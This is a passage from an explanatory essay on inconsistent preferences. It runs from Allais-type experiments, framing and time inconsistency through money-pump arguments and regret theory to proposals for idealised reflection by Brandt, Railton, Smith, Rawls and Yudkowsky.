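0.85u(0) + 0.15u(23) > 0.20u(17) + 0.80u(0),

and subtracting 0.80u(0) leaves 0.05u(0) + 0.15u(23) > 0.20u(17), which is the exact opposite. No set of utilities can satisfy both. The table shows why. Within each pair, tickets 21 to 100 pay the same whichever lottery she picks, so by the independence axiom they should not affect her choice. On the other 20 tickets, the second pair is identical to the first.

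Noise could produce a similar pattern in a related set of choices, known as the common ratio effect. Many people prefer 16 francs for sure to an 80 per cent chance of 21, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of 21 to a 25 per cent chance of 16. Every chance of winning in the second pair is a quarter of what it was in the first, so the difference in expected utility is also a quarter as large. Suppose someone truly prefers the safer option in both pairs, and chooses it 90 per cent of the time in the first. If a standard formula is used to convert differences in expected utility into choice probabilities, she will choose it only 63 per cent of the time in the second. She will then switch from safe to risky 33 per cent of the time and from risky to safe only 6 per cent. The difference in expected utility is the same in both Allais pairs, so noise would explain that pattern only if people made more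 mistakes in one pair than in the other.

Alós-Ferrer and his coauthors tested this with 115 students in Zurich, who faced every pair 11 times. Noise was certainly present, since every student gave different answers to at least one repeated question. The researchers then applied the response-time test from their work on cycles. These are the results for people whose preferences the test revealed in both pairs:

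| Set | Preferred the riskier lottery when the safer one was not certain | Preferred it when the safer one was certain |
|---|---|---|
| Common ratio 1 | 61% | 9% |
| Common ratio 2 | 65% | 12% |
| Common ratio 3 | 52% | 14% |
| Allais 1 | 52% | 37% |
| Allais 2 | 31% | 33% |
| Allais 3 | 53% | 34% |

The gap between the two figures in the first Allais set means that at least 15 per cent of people had the forbidden pair of preferences. The minimum was 18 per cent in the third set, and there was no effect in the second. The common ratio results are much stronger. These conclusions all depend on the same assumptions about errors and response times as the evidence on cycles.

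She judges that 6 extra francs are not worth a 5 per cent risk of losing a certain prize, but that they are worth the same 5 per cent when she will probably win nothing anyway. People rarely notice this conflict unaided if they see the lotteries as lists of prizes and percentages. The ticket table makes it clear, and the statistician Leonard Savage, who had made Allais's choices, changed his mind after setting them out in this way. But someone could study the table and keep both preferences, because if she turned down a certain 17 francs and then drew ticket 3, she would have only herself to blame.

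### The same outcomes in other words

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman published the best-known example of a framing effect in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. A group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group of 155 chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

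Both groups faced the same choice, because if 200 of the 600 live, 400 die. Yet 72 per cent of the first group chose the certain outcome, compared with 22 per cent of the second. Each student saw only one version, so none contradicted herself. But if the groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently had they seen the other version.

People judge the certain programme better in one version and worse in the other. Anyone who saw both versions on one page could find the conflict by subtracting the number saved from the total, but outside an experiment people usually hear one description and have no reason to work out the other. The two versions also may not mean the same thing. The psychologist David Mandel pointed out in 2014 that "200 people will be saved" can mean *at least* 200, and in his experiments the effect disappeared when the wording specified exactly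 200.

Judgements can also change depending on whether people see an option alone or beside another. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), Christopher Hsee asked students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the smaller and $20 for the larger. Students who saw both offered an average of $19 for the smaller and $27 for the larger.

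Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is a defect. Seeing both books together lets a buyer compare the number of entries. A buyer who sees only one cannot notice that her valuation would change if she saw the other. The side-by-side judgement seems better informed for dictionaries, but that need not be true for televisions. A buyer comparing two televisions may pay extra for a difference in brightness that she will never see again once she has one of them at home.

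### When the date approaches

Suppose a woman can have £50 on one date or £70 four weeks later. Psychologists often describe such choices with a hyperbolic formula, which divides a sum by one plus a constant times the delay. With a constant of 0.2 per week, her values are:

| Time until the earlier payment | Value of £50 | Value of £70 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks | 50 ÷ 5 = 10.0 | 70 ÷ 5.8 = 12.1 |
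| 5 weeks | 50 ÷ 2 = 25.0 | 70 ÷ 2.8 = 25.0 |
| None | 50 ÷ 1 = 50.0 | 70 ÷ 1.8 = 38.9 |

She plans to wait for the £70 but abandons the plan once the £50 is less than five weeks away. If she instead discounted both sums by the same percentage for each week of delay, the ratio between their values would stay the same, so she would not change her mind.

Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein reported in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* (1995) that 34 of 36 people switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as the delays to both became shorter. A person who switches contradicts herself only if she makes a plan and reverses it when the time comes. If she makes both choices on the same day, they don't conflict, because £50 today and £50 in 20 weeks are different options. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen tested for reversed plans in *Predicting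 Hunger* (1998) by asking 200 people to choose a snack for the following week, then letting them choose again when the day came. Far more of them chose an unhealthy snack on the day than had chosen one in advance.

This conflict is the easiest of these to notice without help, and many people have seen it in themselves when they set an alarm clock and then switched it off. The conflict resembles the change of mind about the museum job, except that she has learned nothing new and could have predicted the change. Noticing the conflict doesn't settle whether she should trust the preference she had when planning or the one she has while holding the chocolate.

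### Two ways of asking, or two things to value

None of the students in the disease experiment would say they preferred the certain programme because the question contained the word "saved". The wording affected their answers without giving them a reason. The same is true when people set a price by starting from the largest number on the page. These conflicts arise between two ways of asking, so it is fair to suspect an error in at least one answer, though it can be hard to say which. The student might really prefer the P bet and have estimated his price badly, or he may have had no preference between the bets until someone asked.

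The Allais pattern is different, because the person can give a reason for each choice. She values both money and certainty, and only the first pair offers certainty. Similarly, the woman waiting for £70 wants more money and wants it soon, and the woman with three job offers cares about pay, commute and interesting work. These conflicts are harder to call errors, since correcting them means giving less weight to something the person cares about. She would need a better reason to do that than that her choices break an axiom.

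The division is not exact. Seeing two dictionaries together changes the buyer's answer, but it also gives her information she may want to use. And people would rather not want some of the things they want at the last minute, such as the chocolate.

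## Is there anything wrong with intransitive preferences?

The best-known reason for giving up a cycle is that keeping it can cost money. Suppose the woman with three job offers holds the bank's offer (A). She prefers the museum (C) to the bank, the council (B) to the museum, and the bank to the council. A recruiter who controls all three jobs charges her £1 for each swap, too little to change any of her preferences.

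| Trade | She gives up | She receives | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bank | Museum | £1 |
| 2 | Museum | Council | £2 |
| 3 | Council | Bank | £3 |

She now has the job she started with and £3 less, although in every trade she preferred what she received to what she gave up. The recruiter can start again. Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*.

### Mr. S. and the department head

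*Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy, 2014) traces the money-pump argument to *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955), which credits Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation with the idea for its example. In the example, Mr. S. can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each time the higher rank outweighs $500. But he prefers assistant to full, because $1,000 outweighs the rank. He pays the department head $25 to move from assistant to associate, and another $25 to move from associate to full. The head then offers to arrange the assistant professorship he started with.

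Davidson and colleagues also gave an argument that doesn't depend on bribery. They defined a rational choice as one where the chooser prefers no other option to the one selected. Mr. S. cannot make such a choice from the three contracts, because whichever he picks, he prefers another.

Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, questions that argument. He treats a preference as a judgement about what to choose when only two options are available, and such judgements need not settle a choice among three. If all the contracts were offered at once, Mr. S. might consider them equally worth choosing. Rabinowicz calls a cycle *benign* if the person can still judge at least one option in the whole set worth choosing, and *vicious* if she cannot. A benign cycle would let the woman choose at a meeting where she had to accept one of her three jobs, but it would not protect her from the recruiter,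 who only offers her two at a time.

### Seeing the trades coming

The recruiter's scheme seems to work only if the woman doesn't know what he will offer next. The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that a trader who sees what is coming can turn down an offer and stop the pump, because he "need not act as if he wore blinders". If the woman loses money only because the recruiter knows more than she does, we can't infer anything about her rationality from her loss.

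Philosophers make this precise with *backward induction*, in which a person works out what she would do at the last step and reasons back from there. At the third trade, the woman would swap the council for the bank. So at the second, she is choosing between stopping with the museum, having paid £1, and ending up with the bank, having paid £3. She prefers the museum, so she would stop. The first trade is therefore a choice between keeping the bank and having the museum for £1. She takes the museum and makes no more trades, so she ends up with a job she prefers to the one she had.

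Rabinowicz found a way round this defence by making the recruiter persistent. There are still three rounds, but if she refuses an offer, the recruiter repeats it in the next round. What she ends up with depends only on how many times she trades:

| Trades made | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Bank, nothing paid |
| One | Museum, £1 paid |
| Two | Council, £2 paid |
| Three | Bank, £3 paid |

She prefers each result to the one above it, so she will trade in the last round whatever she has done before. In the second round she knows this, so she trades, because trading will take her one step further down the table than refusing would. In the first round, refusing would lead to two trades and the council, while trading would lead to three trades and the bank. She prefers the bank at £3 to the council at £2, so she accepts, knowing how it will end. She could have kept the bank without paying by refusing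 all three trades, but she correctly predicts that she would accept the later ones.

The reasoning requires her to trust her future self even in situations she could reach only by choosing irrationally. After one foolish refusal, she might reasonably wonder whether she would make another. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz, 2001) describes a different series of choices that avoids this assumption. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz) later gave a shorter series, and Gustafsson bases his defence of transitivity on it in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

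In this version the woman again holds the bank's offer, and the recruiter announces three steps:

1. She can pay him £1 to go away, and keep the bank.
2. If she refuses, he will offer her the council in exchange for the bank.
3. If she refuses that too, he will offer her the museum in exchange for the bank.

At step 3 she would take the museum, which she prefers to the bank. So at step 2 she is choosing between the council and the museum, and would take the council. At step 1 she is therefore choosing between the council and paying £1 for the bank, and she pays. She faces no further choices, and she never has to predict how she would behave after a mistake. If adding the same sum of money to every option leaves her preferences unchanged, a longer version can make her pay over a million dollars.

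Gustafsson accepts that paying the £1 is the sensible thing for her to do, given her preferences. His target is the preferences, because they are the reason why she cannot count on herself to refuse all three offers. He lists the premises he needs:

| Premise | What it means for the woman |
|---|---|
| Preferences have a margin | If she prefers one job to another, she would pay at least some tiny sum to get it |
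| Backward induction | As long as she has made no irrational choice, she chooses rationally and expects to continue doing so |
| Separability | What she should choose at any step depends only on what she can still get |
| Unexploitability | It is irrational to pay knowingly for something she could have kept for free |
| Possibility | Someone could offer her these options in this order |
| No rational luck | If her preferences would force her into irrationality in some possible situation, they are irrational even if that situation never arises |

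The first two are modest. Critics have mostly attacked separability, and the possibility premise becomes important once people start describing their options more finely.

### Sticking to a plan

The woman might keep her cyclic preferences but resolve to refuse every offer. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this *resolute choice*. A resolute person looks at everything she could end up with, picks a result worth choosing, and follows the plan that leads to it. If she plans to keep the bank, she will turn down the museum at step 3, even though she would have taken it without the plan.

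She rejects separability when she sticks to her plan, because her choice at step 3 then depends on an earlier decision. Sticking to a plan also requires a benign cycle, because she has nothing to plan for if she thinks none of the possible results is worth choosing.

Gustafsson considers why she might refuse the museum at step 3. If she still prefers it, all things considered, she is acting against her own preference, which he thinks is irrational. She may instead have changed her preference when she adopted the plan, but then she has escaped by giving up her cyclic preferences, as the money-pump argument was meant to show she should. She may say that she cannot depart from the plan, but people can abandon plans. Or she may care about keeping to a plan for its own sake, and he sees no reason why she should once the plan no longer serves its purpose. He likewise rejects a preference for not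 being money-pumped. By the time she is choosing between the council and the bank with £3 paid, she can no longer keep the bank for free, and caring about that lost chance is like finishing a bad meal because one has paid for it.

McClennen thinks adopting a plan changes how a person evaluates her later options. Rabinowicz agrees that some people have this kind of self-control and that it is worth having. But he denies that rationality requires it, because he thinks we can judge a decision only by the beliefs and values a person has when she makes it. He accepts that this leaves the woman open to exploitation, though he doubts that being exploitable shows that a person is irrational.

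One of his examples is about belief. Suppose a man thinks there is a one-in-five chance that someone will brainwash him into giving a claim a probability of 1/2 when the evidence supports 3/4. He buys two bets at prices that are fair by his present estimates. The first costs £1 and pays £5 if he is brainwashed. The second costs £15 and pays £20 if the claim is true, with a full refund if he isn't brainwashed. If he is brainwashed, he makes £4 on the first bet but loses £5 on the second, because he now thinks it is worth only £10 and sells it back for that. If he isn't, he loses the £1 he paid for the first bet. He loses £1 either way, and Rabinowicz shows that he can be made to lose money even if he foresees this, provided the bookmaker is persistent and adds a small bonus to each bet. Yet the man is surely right to distrust the beliefs that a brainwasher would give him.

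The comparison is imperfect, as Rabinowicz acknowledges, because the woman doesn't expect her preferences to get worse. His other example is a married couple who share their money but decide separately how to spend it. The wife prefers y to x and x to z, while her husband prefers z to y. A trader gives the wife y in exchange for x, then the husband z for y, then the wife x for z, and charges for each trade. The couple lose money, though neither spouse's preferences are cyclic. If a person over time is like this couple, each of her decisions may be rational even though together they lose her money. But the couple lose money because they disagree, whereas the woman has the same three preferences at every step, so it is harder to excuse her loss as a failure of coordination.

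### Regret and good manners

Even if the pump works, the woman may have good reasons for her cycle. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden suggested one in *Regret Theory* (1982). In their theory, how much a person values an option depends partly on what she rejected to get it. She will feel regret if the rejected option turns out better and will rejoice if it turns out worse, and one large difference matters more to her than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

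Suppose she can have one of three tickets, which pay according to the roll of a die:

| Ticket | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0 | £10 | £20 |
| B | £10 | £20 | £0 |
| C | £20 | £0 | £10 |

Every ticket gives her an equal chance of £0, £10 and £20, so expected utility theory requires her to be indifferent between them. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose she squares each difference between the tickets before weighing it. A does better than B by £20 on a 5 or 6, which counts for 400. B does better by £10 in each of the other two cases, which counts for 100 + 100 = 200, so she chooses A. By the same calculation, she chooses B over C and C over A.

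She chooses a ticket that will pay less than its rival two times out of three, because she would most regret having chosen the rival in the third case. She would even pay £1 to swap C for B, which makes the differences £19 in favour of B and £11 twice in favour of C. The squared differences total 361 for B and 242 for C, so she still prefers B. A critic will point out that she is paying to exchange one ticket for another with the same chance of each prize. Loomes and Sugden thought it could be rational to anticipate regret and take it into account. A defender can add that these preferences are for choices between two tickets, whereas someone halfway through a money pump has turned down more than one ticket and could regret any of them.

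Paul Anand gave a simpler example in *The Philosophy of Intransitive Preference* (1993). A dinner guest would take a large apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. The host is out of oranges and brings a large apple and a small one. The guest politely takes the small one, and Anand sees no reason to call that irrational. He reviewed the usual arguments for transitivity, including the money pump and the claim that transitivity is part of what "prefer" means, and found none of them sufficient. He also argued that redescribing the options can make intransitive behaviour transitive, and the reverse. The guest's cycle disappears, for example, if being greedy by taking the larger of two apples counts as part of the option. If so, it is unclear what mistake a person with cyclic preferences is making.

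### When is home a different place?

The philosopher John Broome discusses this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991), using the example of a traveller named Maurice. Given a choice between Rome and mountaineering, Maurice prefers Rome, because mountains frighten him. Between Rome and staying at home, he prefers home, because sightseeing bores him. But between home and mountaineering, he prefers mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home.

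Maurice can answer that home is really two options. One is home, having turned down Rome. The other is home, having turned down the mountains, and only that one makes him a coward. His preferences then form a ranking:

1. Home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, having turned down the mountains

Nothing looks wrong with this defence. The difficulty, as with the job offers, is that the same move would remove any cycle.

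A Humean, following David Hume, believes that no preference is irrational in itself. A moderate Humean also believes that some *patterns* of preference, such as cycles, are irrational. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome used Maurice's case to argue that she cannot consistently believe both. If no preference is irrational in itself, she cannot object when Maurice prefers one way of staying at home to another, however trivial the difference. But unless she can object to some such preferences, she can never show that anyone's choices form a cycle.

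Broome would treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Otherwise, rationality requires indifference between them. Maurice may plausibly care about cowardice, so he can still count staying at home as two different outcomes. He could not do so just because a different brochure was lying on the table. The dinner guest can appeal to manners, and the woman with the tickets can appeal to regret if it is reasonable to mind it. The people in the lottery experiments would have more trouble, because a 32 per cent chance of $475 doesn't seem to become a different outcome when the alternative pays $500 instead of $450.

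Gustafsson adopts almost the same rule, and uses it to deal with a gap in the money-pump argument. Suppose Maurice also prefers mountaineering to home-having-turned-down-Rome, so that his preferences form a cycle even under the finer description. Nobody can use this cycle to pump him for money, because nobody can offer him a choice between mountaineering and an option that exists only when the alternative is Rome. Gustafsson replies that Maurice may care about cowardice but not about the alternative as such. The option he likes is therefore "home, without being a coward", and someone could offer him a choice between that and mountaineering, perhaps in a week when his doctor has forbidden climbing but he could still go.

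Applying the restriction requires a view about which differences are worth caring about, but many economists hoped to judge the consistency of people's preferences without judging their content. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* argues that standard decision theory takes for granted a description of the options that captures everything relevant to the person, so Broome's argument does not refute moderate Humeanism. On that view, Maurice decides for himself whether staying home counts as one option or two, and transitivity applies afterwards.

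His other choices help to check whether he is sincere. If he minds cowardice, he should be willing to give something up to avoid it in other situations. He is probably making excuses if he minds it only when someone has pointed out his cycle. For someone who passes that check, the two approaches will often agree. They disagree about a person who sincerely and consistently cares about something that seems to give nobody a reason, such as which options were available.

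### Why become more consistent?

Suppose the woman has tried all these defences and accepts that her cycle is irrational. She still has to decide which preference to change. Reversing any one of the three would stop the recruiter, and the pump argument gives her no reason to reverse one rather than another, though later writers have proposed rules for choosing.

Replacing one preference with a gap, so that she leaves two options unranked, would be a smaller change, but it carries a milder version of the same risk. Suppose she cannot rank the bank against the museum, even with £1 taken off either one. She may swap the bank for the museum, then pay £1 to swap back, without ever choosing something she ranks lower than what she gives up. She has again paid for what she could have kept. Gustafsson notes that this is a poor way to exploit someone, because nothing compels her to make the second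 trade. He thinks gaps are irrational too, but needs further premises to show it.

Some people ask why she should reform at all. The pump is supposed to embarrass her because she prefers the bank with nothing paid to the bank with £3 paid. But she also prefers the bank at £3 to the council at £2, the council at £2 to the museum at £1, and the museum at £1 to the bank she started with. Going by those three preferences, she has made three improvements and wasted nothing. To say that she lost £3 for no reason is to favour one of her preferences over the other three, and it is not obvious why she should do that from her own point of view. She could even remove the embarrassment and keep the cycle by ceasing to care about small sums of money.

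In practice, the preference for keeping £3 seems by far the safest of the four. It involves no trade-off between pay, commute and interest, and she would struggle to find a reason against it. But this is a judgement about the merits of particular preferences, and it doesn't follow from the demand for consistency.

Changing her preferences won't necessarily make her better off, either. Gustafsson claims only that it is irrational to have preferences that would make her pay if she met a money pump, not that consistent preferences are useful or that money pumps are likely. Few people ever meet a recruiter who controls three jobs and keeps making offers after being turned down. If she reverses her preference for the museum over the bank, she protects herself against him, but she may spend the next ten years commuting 80 minutes to a job that interests her less.

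## How is idealised reflection supposed to remove contradictions?

The money-pump argument gives the woman with three job offers a motive to change one of her preferences, but no way to choose which. Several writers have described a kind of ideal reflection that might help her choose. Most of them wanted to define what is good for a person, what is right, or what a powerful machine should do by asking what people would want after such reflection. Although they weren't trying to repair cycles, each proposal includes a procedure that we can test on contradictory preferences.

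### Facts and repetition

The philosopher Richard Brandt described one of the simplest procedures, which he called "cognitive psychotherapy", in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). A person confronts each of her current desires with the relevant facts, as vividly as she can and as often as it takes. For Brandt, a desire is rational if it would survive "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995). Nobody may praise, scold or reward her along the way, so Brandt could describe the reflection as value-free.

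Brandt's procedure requires a person to call the facts to mind repeatedly because he thought people acquire many desires and aversions by association, as when a child bitten by one dog comes to fear all dogs. Learning that most dogs are harmless won't remove the fear at once, but thinking of that fact whenever a dog comes near may remove it over time. Brandt expected the same of desires that early deprivation had made too strong. A woman whose parents were always short of money might crave a high salary long after she has savings of her own, and the craving might weaken if she often reminded herself of those savings. The procedure removes a contradiction if it makes one of the conflicting desires fade.

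### A better-informed adviser

In *Moral Realism*, the philosopher Peter Railton (1986) distinguished the actual person from an adviser, who is the same person with full information and no errors of reasoning. On his account, what is good for the actual person is what the adviser would want her to want. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, reconstructs the account with Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie's adviser knows that clear liquids would help and milk would not, so he would want Lonnie to want clear liquids.

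The adviser may want things for the actual person that he does not want for himself. A fully informed Lonnie does not need a doctor's opinion, but he might well want the actual Lonnie to get one. Railton also thought that people could move towards the adviser's answer without consulting him. If Lonnie happens to drink some clear liquids and feels better, he may gradually come to want them whenever he is ill.

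Lonnie's desires conflict because he wants to recover and also wants milk, which won't help. Learning this resolves the conflict, since he wants the milk only as a means to recovery. Information may not resolve a conflict between ends. As Zhuang explains, Railton considers a person rational if she takes effective means to whatever she wants. An adviser who knew everything about the three jobs and still preferred them in a circle would not be choosing poor means to any end, at least until she met the recruiter, but she would have no single job to recommend.

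### Making desires fit together

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) requires more than information. As Smith restates the test in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), a person's beliefs about how to get what she wants must be complete and correct. She must want whatever she would want if she vividly imagined having it. Her desires must also be suitably general and form a set that is as coherent and unified as possible.

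A person reflecting in this way makes her desires more unified by looking for a general desire that would explain and justify several specific ones. Suppose a man likes having lunch with his sister, playing in a local band and helping his neighbour with her garden. He might see that he wants to spend his time among people he knows well. That general desire could give him a new one, such as joining the neighbour's allotment society, and could weaken his wish for a job abroad. Smith expected large changes, writing in "Internal Reasons", as quoted in a review in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service, that systematic reasoning "creates new underived desires and destroys old".

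If coherence includes transitivity, a fully coherent set of desires can't contain a cycle, so contradictions disappear here almost by definition. Smith also requires the strength of a desire for a means to be in proportion to the strength of the desire for the end and to the person's confidence that the means will work. If the woman's desire for each job has a fixed strength, the three strengths can't form a cycle, just as three people's heights can't. But she may not be willing to make her desires this systematic. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, argues that rational deliberation doesn't require it. The woman could think carefully about the museum job without having a general theory of what she wants from work.

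John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), also works towards a system, but it starts from judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A Harvard course handout, *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), sets out a basic version in steps:

1. Start with your moral judgements, both particular ("what he did was wrong because it hurt her") and general ("one ought to keep one's promises").
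2. Set aside any that you made without knowing the facts, while upset, with something to gain or lose, or with little confidence, and any that do not last.
3. Propose principles that would lead someone to make the remaining judgements.
4. Where a principle conflicts with a judgement, revise one of them.
5. Repeat the fourth step until nothing conflicts.

In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts her judgements and principles until they are consistent. In the *wide* version, which Rawls preferred, she also considers rival principles and the arguments for them, and may end up with quite different views. Any judgement can in principle be revised, even the ones she was surest of at the start.

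The method needs some adapting to deal with preferences. If the woman set aside every judgement in which she had something to gain or lose, she would have none left about her own career. Rawls also gives no rule for the fourth step. The handout lists three options: choosing arbitrarily, making the change that seems most plausible, or making the one that really is most plausible. It also discusses whether a person needs to revise her judgements only when she notices a conflict. If so, she could reach equilibrium by being lazy or bad at logic, and a woman who never compared her three answers would already be in equilibrium.

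### Extrapolating a volition

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) addresses a different problem, which is what to have an extremely powerful AI do. It proposes that the AI work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. The AI would then act on those wishes as far as they agree. It would start with detailed knowledge of people's minds and the world, and use it to predict the results of their reflection for them.

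In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

In another example, facts alone are not enough to resolve the conflict. Fred wants to kill Steve and says Steve must be stopped from hurting people. His real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. He hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and if he did, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted Steve dead. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky is using a *meta-preference*, a preference about one's own preferences, to decide which of two conflicting desires should go. Brandt's procedure gives such preferences no special role.

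Yudkowsky does not assume that extrapolation will remove every conflict, and he names two ways it can fail. *Spread* is unpredictability, which is high when a person might grow into several different people depending on choices she has not yet made. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as in his example of someone who would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. The woman with the job offers is similarly muddled. A third measure, *distance*, is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now.

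When spread and muddle are too high, the AI "does not guess". It leaves the problem pending, asks a programmer or shuts itself down safely. Where a person's future depends on a decision she has not made, it should leave her options open. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. The strength and clarity of preferences matter as well as the number of people who hold them, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. He called his three measures ad hoc and expected to replace them. A later description, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, still restricts the AI to things that most people, once extrapolated, would predictably want. This approach is more cautious than the others because the AI doesn't have to resolve a conflict that survives extrapolation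 and can simply not act on it.

### One cycle, two procedures

Brandt's procedure and Rawls's can treat the same cycle very differently. One example is the cycle of the woman who prefers the bank to the council, the council to the museum, and the museum to the bank, again assuming that pay gets 40 per cent of the weight, commute 35 and interest 25.

In Brandt's procedure, she thinks hard about what each job would be like, picturing the crowded train to the bank, the forms at the council and what she would do with the extra salary. Suppose she has been overrating money because of her childhood, and the weight she gives to pay drops from 40 to 5. The commute now has 35 of the remaining 65 points, which is more than half, so it decides every comparison. She ranks the council first, the museum second and the bank third, so she no longer prefers the bank to the council.

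But if the weight on pay had dropped only to 20, she would have corrected a real mistake and still kept all three preferences, and therefore the cycle. The outcome of Brandt's procedure depends on facts about the jobs and how she responds to them. The cycle itself makes no difference unless transitivity counts as a demand of logic, and Broome, Anand and others disagree about whether it does.

To use Rawls's method, she treats her three preferences as judgements and looks for a principle that fits them. The rule that produced her cycle fits all three: take the job that wins on the more heavily weighted criteria. If she stopped there, she would be in narrow reflective equilibrium, and her preferences would still form a cycle.

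Rawls would want her to keep reflecting. He thought people might revise their judgements once they saw the principles behind them, even when the principles fitted perfectly. In wide reflection, she also considers the principle of transitivity and the arguments for and against it. If she accepts it, she cannot keep all three judgements, so she has a reason to look for another principle. She might value each feature of the jobs in money. Suppose she works 230 days a year and would pay £20 to avoid an hour's travel. Suppose also that, compared with the work at the council, she values the more interesting work at the bank at an extra £5,000 a year and at the museum at an extra £10,000.

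| | Pay | Hours of travel a year | Cost of travel | Value of interesting work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | £60,000 | 613 | £12,260 | £5,000 | £52,740 |
| Council | £50,000 | 153 | £3,060 | £0 | £46,940 |
| Museum | £40,000 | 345 | £6,900 | £10,000 | £43,100 |

These prices fit two of her judgements but put the bank above the museum. She can either give up her preference for the museum over the bank or decide that the prices are wrong. If she tripled the value of interesting work, the museum would come first by £360 and the bank would stay above the council. She would then have to give up her preference for the council over the museum instead.

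In Brandt's procedure, her psychology determines which preference she loses, if any, whereas in Rawls's she has to decide. Her cyclic preferences can put her under pressure to revise something, but only once she has accepted a principle that rules them out.

### The argument in four premises

People who expect reflection to remove contradictions often rely on an argument like this:

1. Contradictions in a person's preferences come from ignorance, inattention or faulty reasoning.
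2. Reflection removes ignorance, inattention and faulty reasoning.
3. The preferences that remain are consistent, and they are the same however she reflects.
4. She has reason to accept them in place of the ones she has now.

The argument is more ambitious than most of the proposals. According to the handout on reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method does not assume that there is a unique endpoint, or even that anyone will reach one. Yudkowsky accepted that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different self-consistent results, and did not mind this as long as people liked living with the outcome.

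To refute the claim about where contradictions come from, it would be enough to find one person who knows the relevant facts, has all her preferences in view, makes no mistake in reasoning and still has cyclic preferences. The woman with the job offers may be such a person, since she can apply her weights without error and get a cycle every time. A defender of the claim would have to say either that she is wrong to ignore the size of the differences, or that having a cycle is itself a mistake in reasoning. The second answer makes the claim true by definition, so the claim no longer explains where the cycle came from.

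Ideal reflection removes ignorance and error by definition, so the claim that reflection removes them could be false only of real people. They may find more facts than they can hold in mind, or make new mistakes while correcting old ones. Repeated reflection could also change a preference without correcting any error. For example, a man who thinks often and vividly about how factories make sausages may lose his taste for them, although he has learned nothing new and had no false beliefs about sausages. Researchers can test how far real reflection falls short of the ideal by showing people their contradictions and seeing what they do.

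The premise about what remains after reflection claims both that the result is always consistent and that it is always the same for a given person. The first claim would be false if a preference cycle survived faultless reflection, and the second if two equally careful courses of reflection led the same person to different rankings.

Smith once defended a much stronger claim, that all possible rational beings would converge on the same basic desires. He now thinks his argument for it failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each reach reflective equilibrium after considering the other's arguments. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who judges acts by principles that people could agree on. To say which of them went wrong, Smith would need to know whose starting points were credible. He could not settle that by appealing to the values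 on which ideal reasoners converge, because their convergence was what he was trying to establish. (He now hopes to derive moral conclusions from the nature of agency instead.)

Smith's difficulty can arise within one life, although disagreement between two people doesn't show that one person could reach two different conclusions. If the woman could decide on reflection to put either the museum or the bank first, without an obvious error in either case, anyone who called one result a mistake would need an independent reason to prefer the other. Extrapolating further may not help. In *CEV*, an online discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal, a commenter objected that the more we extrapolate people, the harder it becomes for their wishes to cohere.

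The last premise would be false if a person could learn what she would want after perfect reflection and still have no reason to care. For example, a man who feels nothing for music might have no reason to care that his informed self would love it.

### "You have not reflected enough"

Some people offer themselves as counterexamples to the claim that reflection removes contradictions, usually in online debates about whether utilities can represent what people want. A person's preferences over lotteries fit expected utility theory only if they satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. (Continuity means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.) In one exchange, a participant claimed that people's statements of their preferences can be inconsistent but the preferences themselves cannot, and that reflection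 would in practice lead to a single consistent set. Another replied that, after years of reflection, their preferences violated independence and continuity, and that they endorsed these violations.

The second participant considered transitivity an obvious requirement, so this report is not evidence that cyclic preferences survive reflection. But it counts against the broader hope that reflection will make people's preferences fit all of the standard theory. The usual reply is that such people have not reflected enough.

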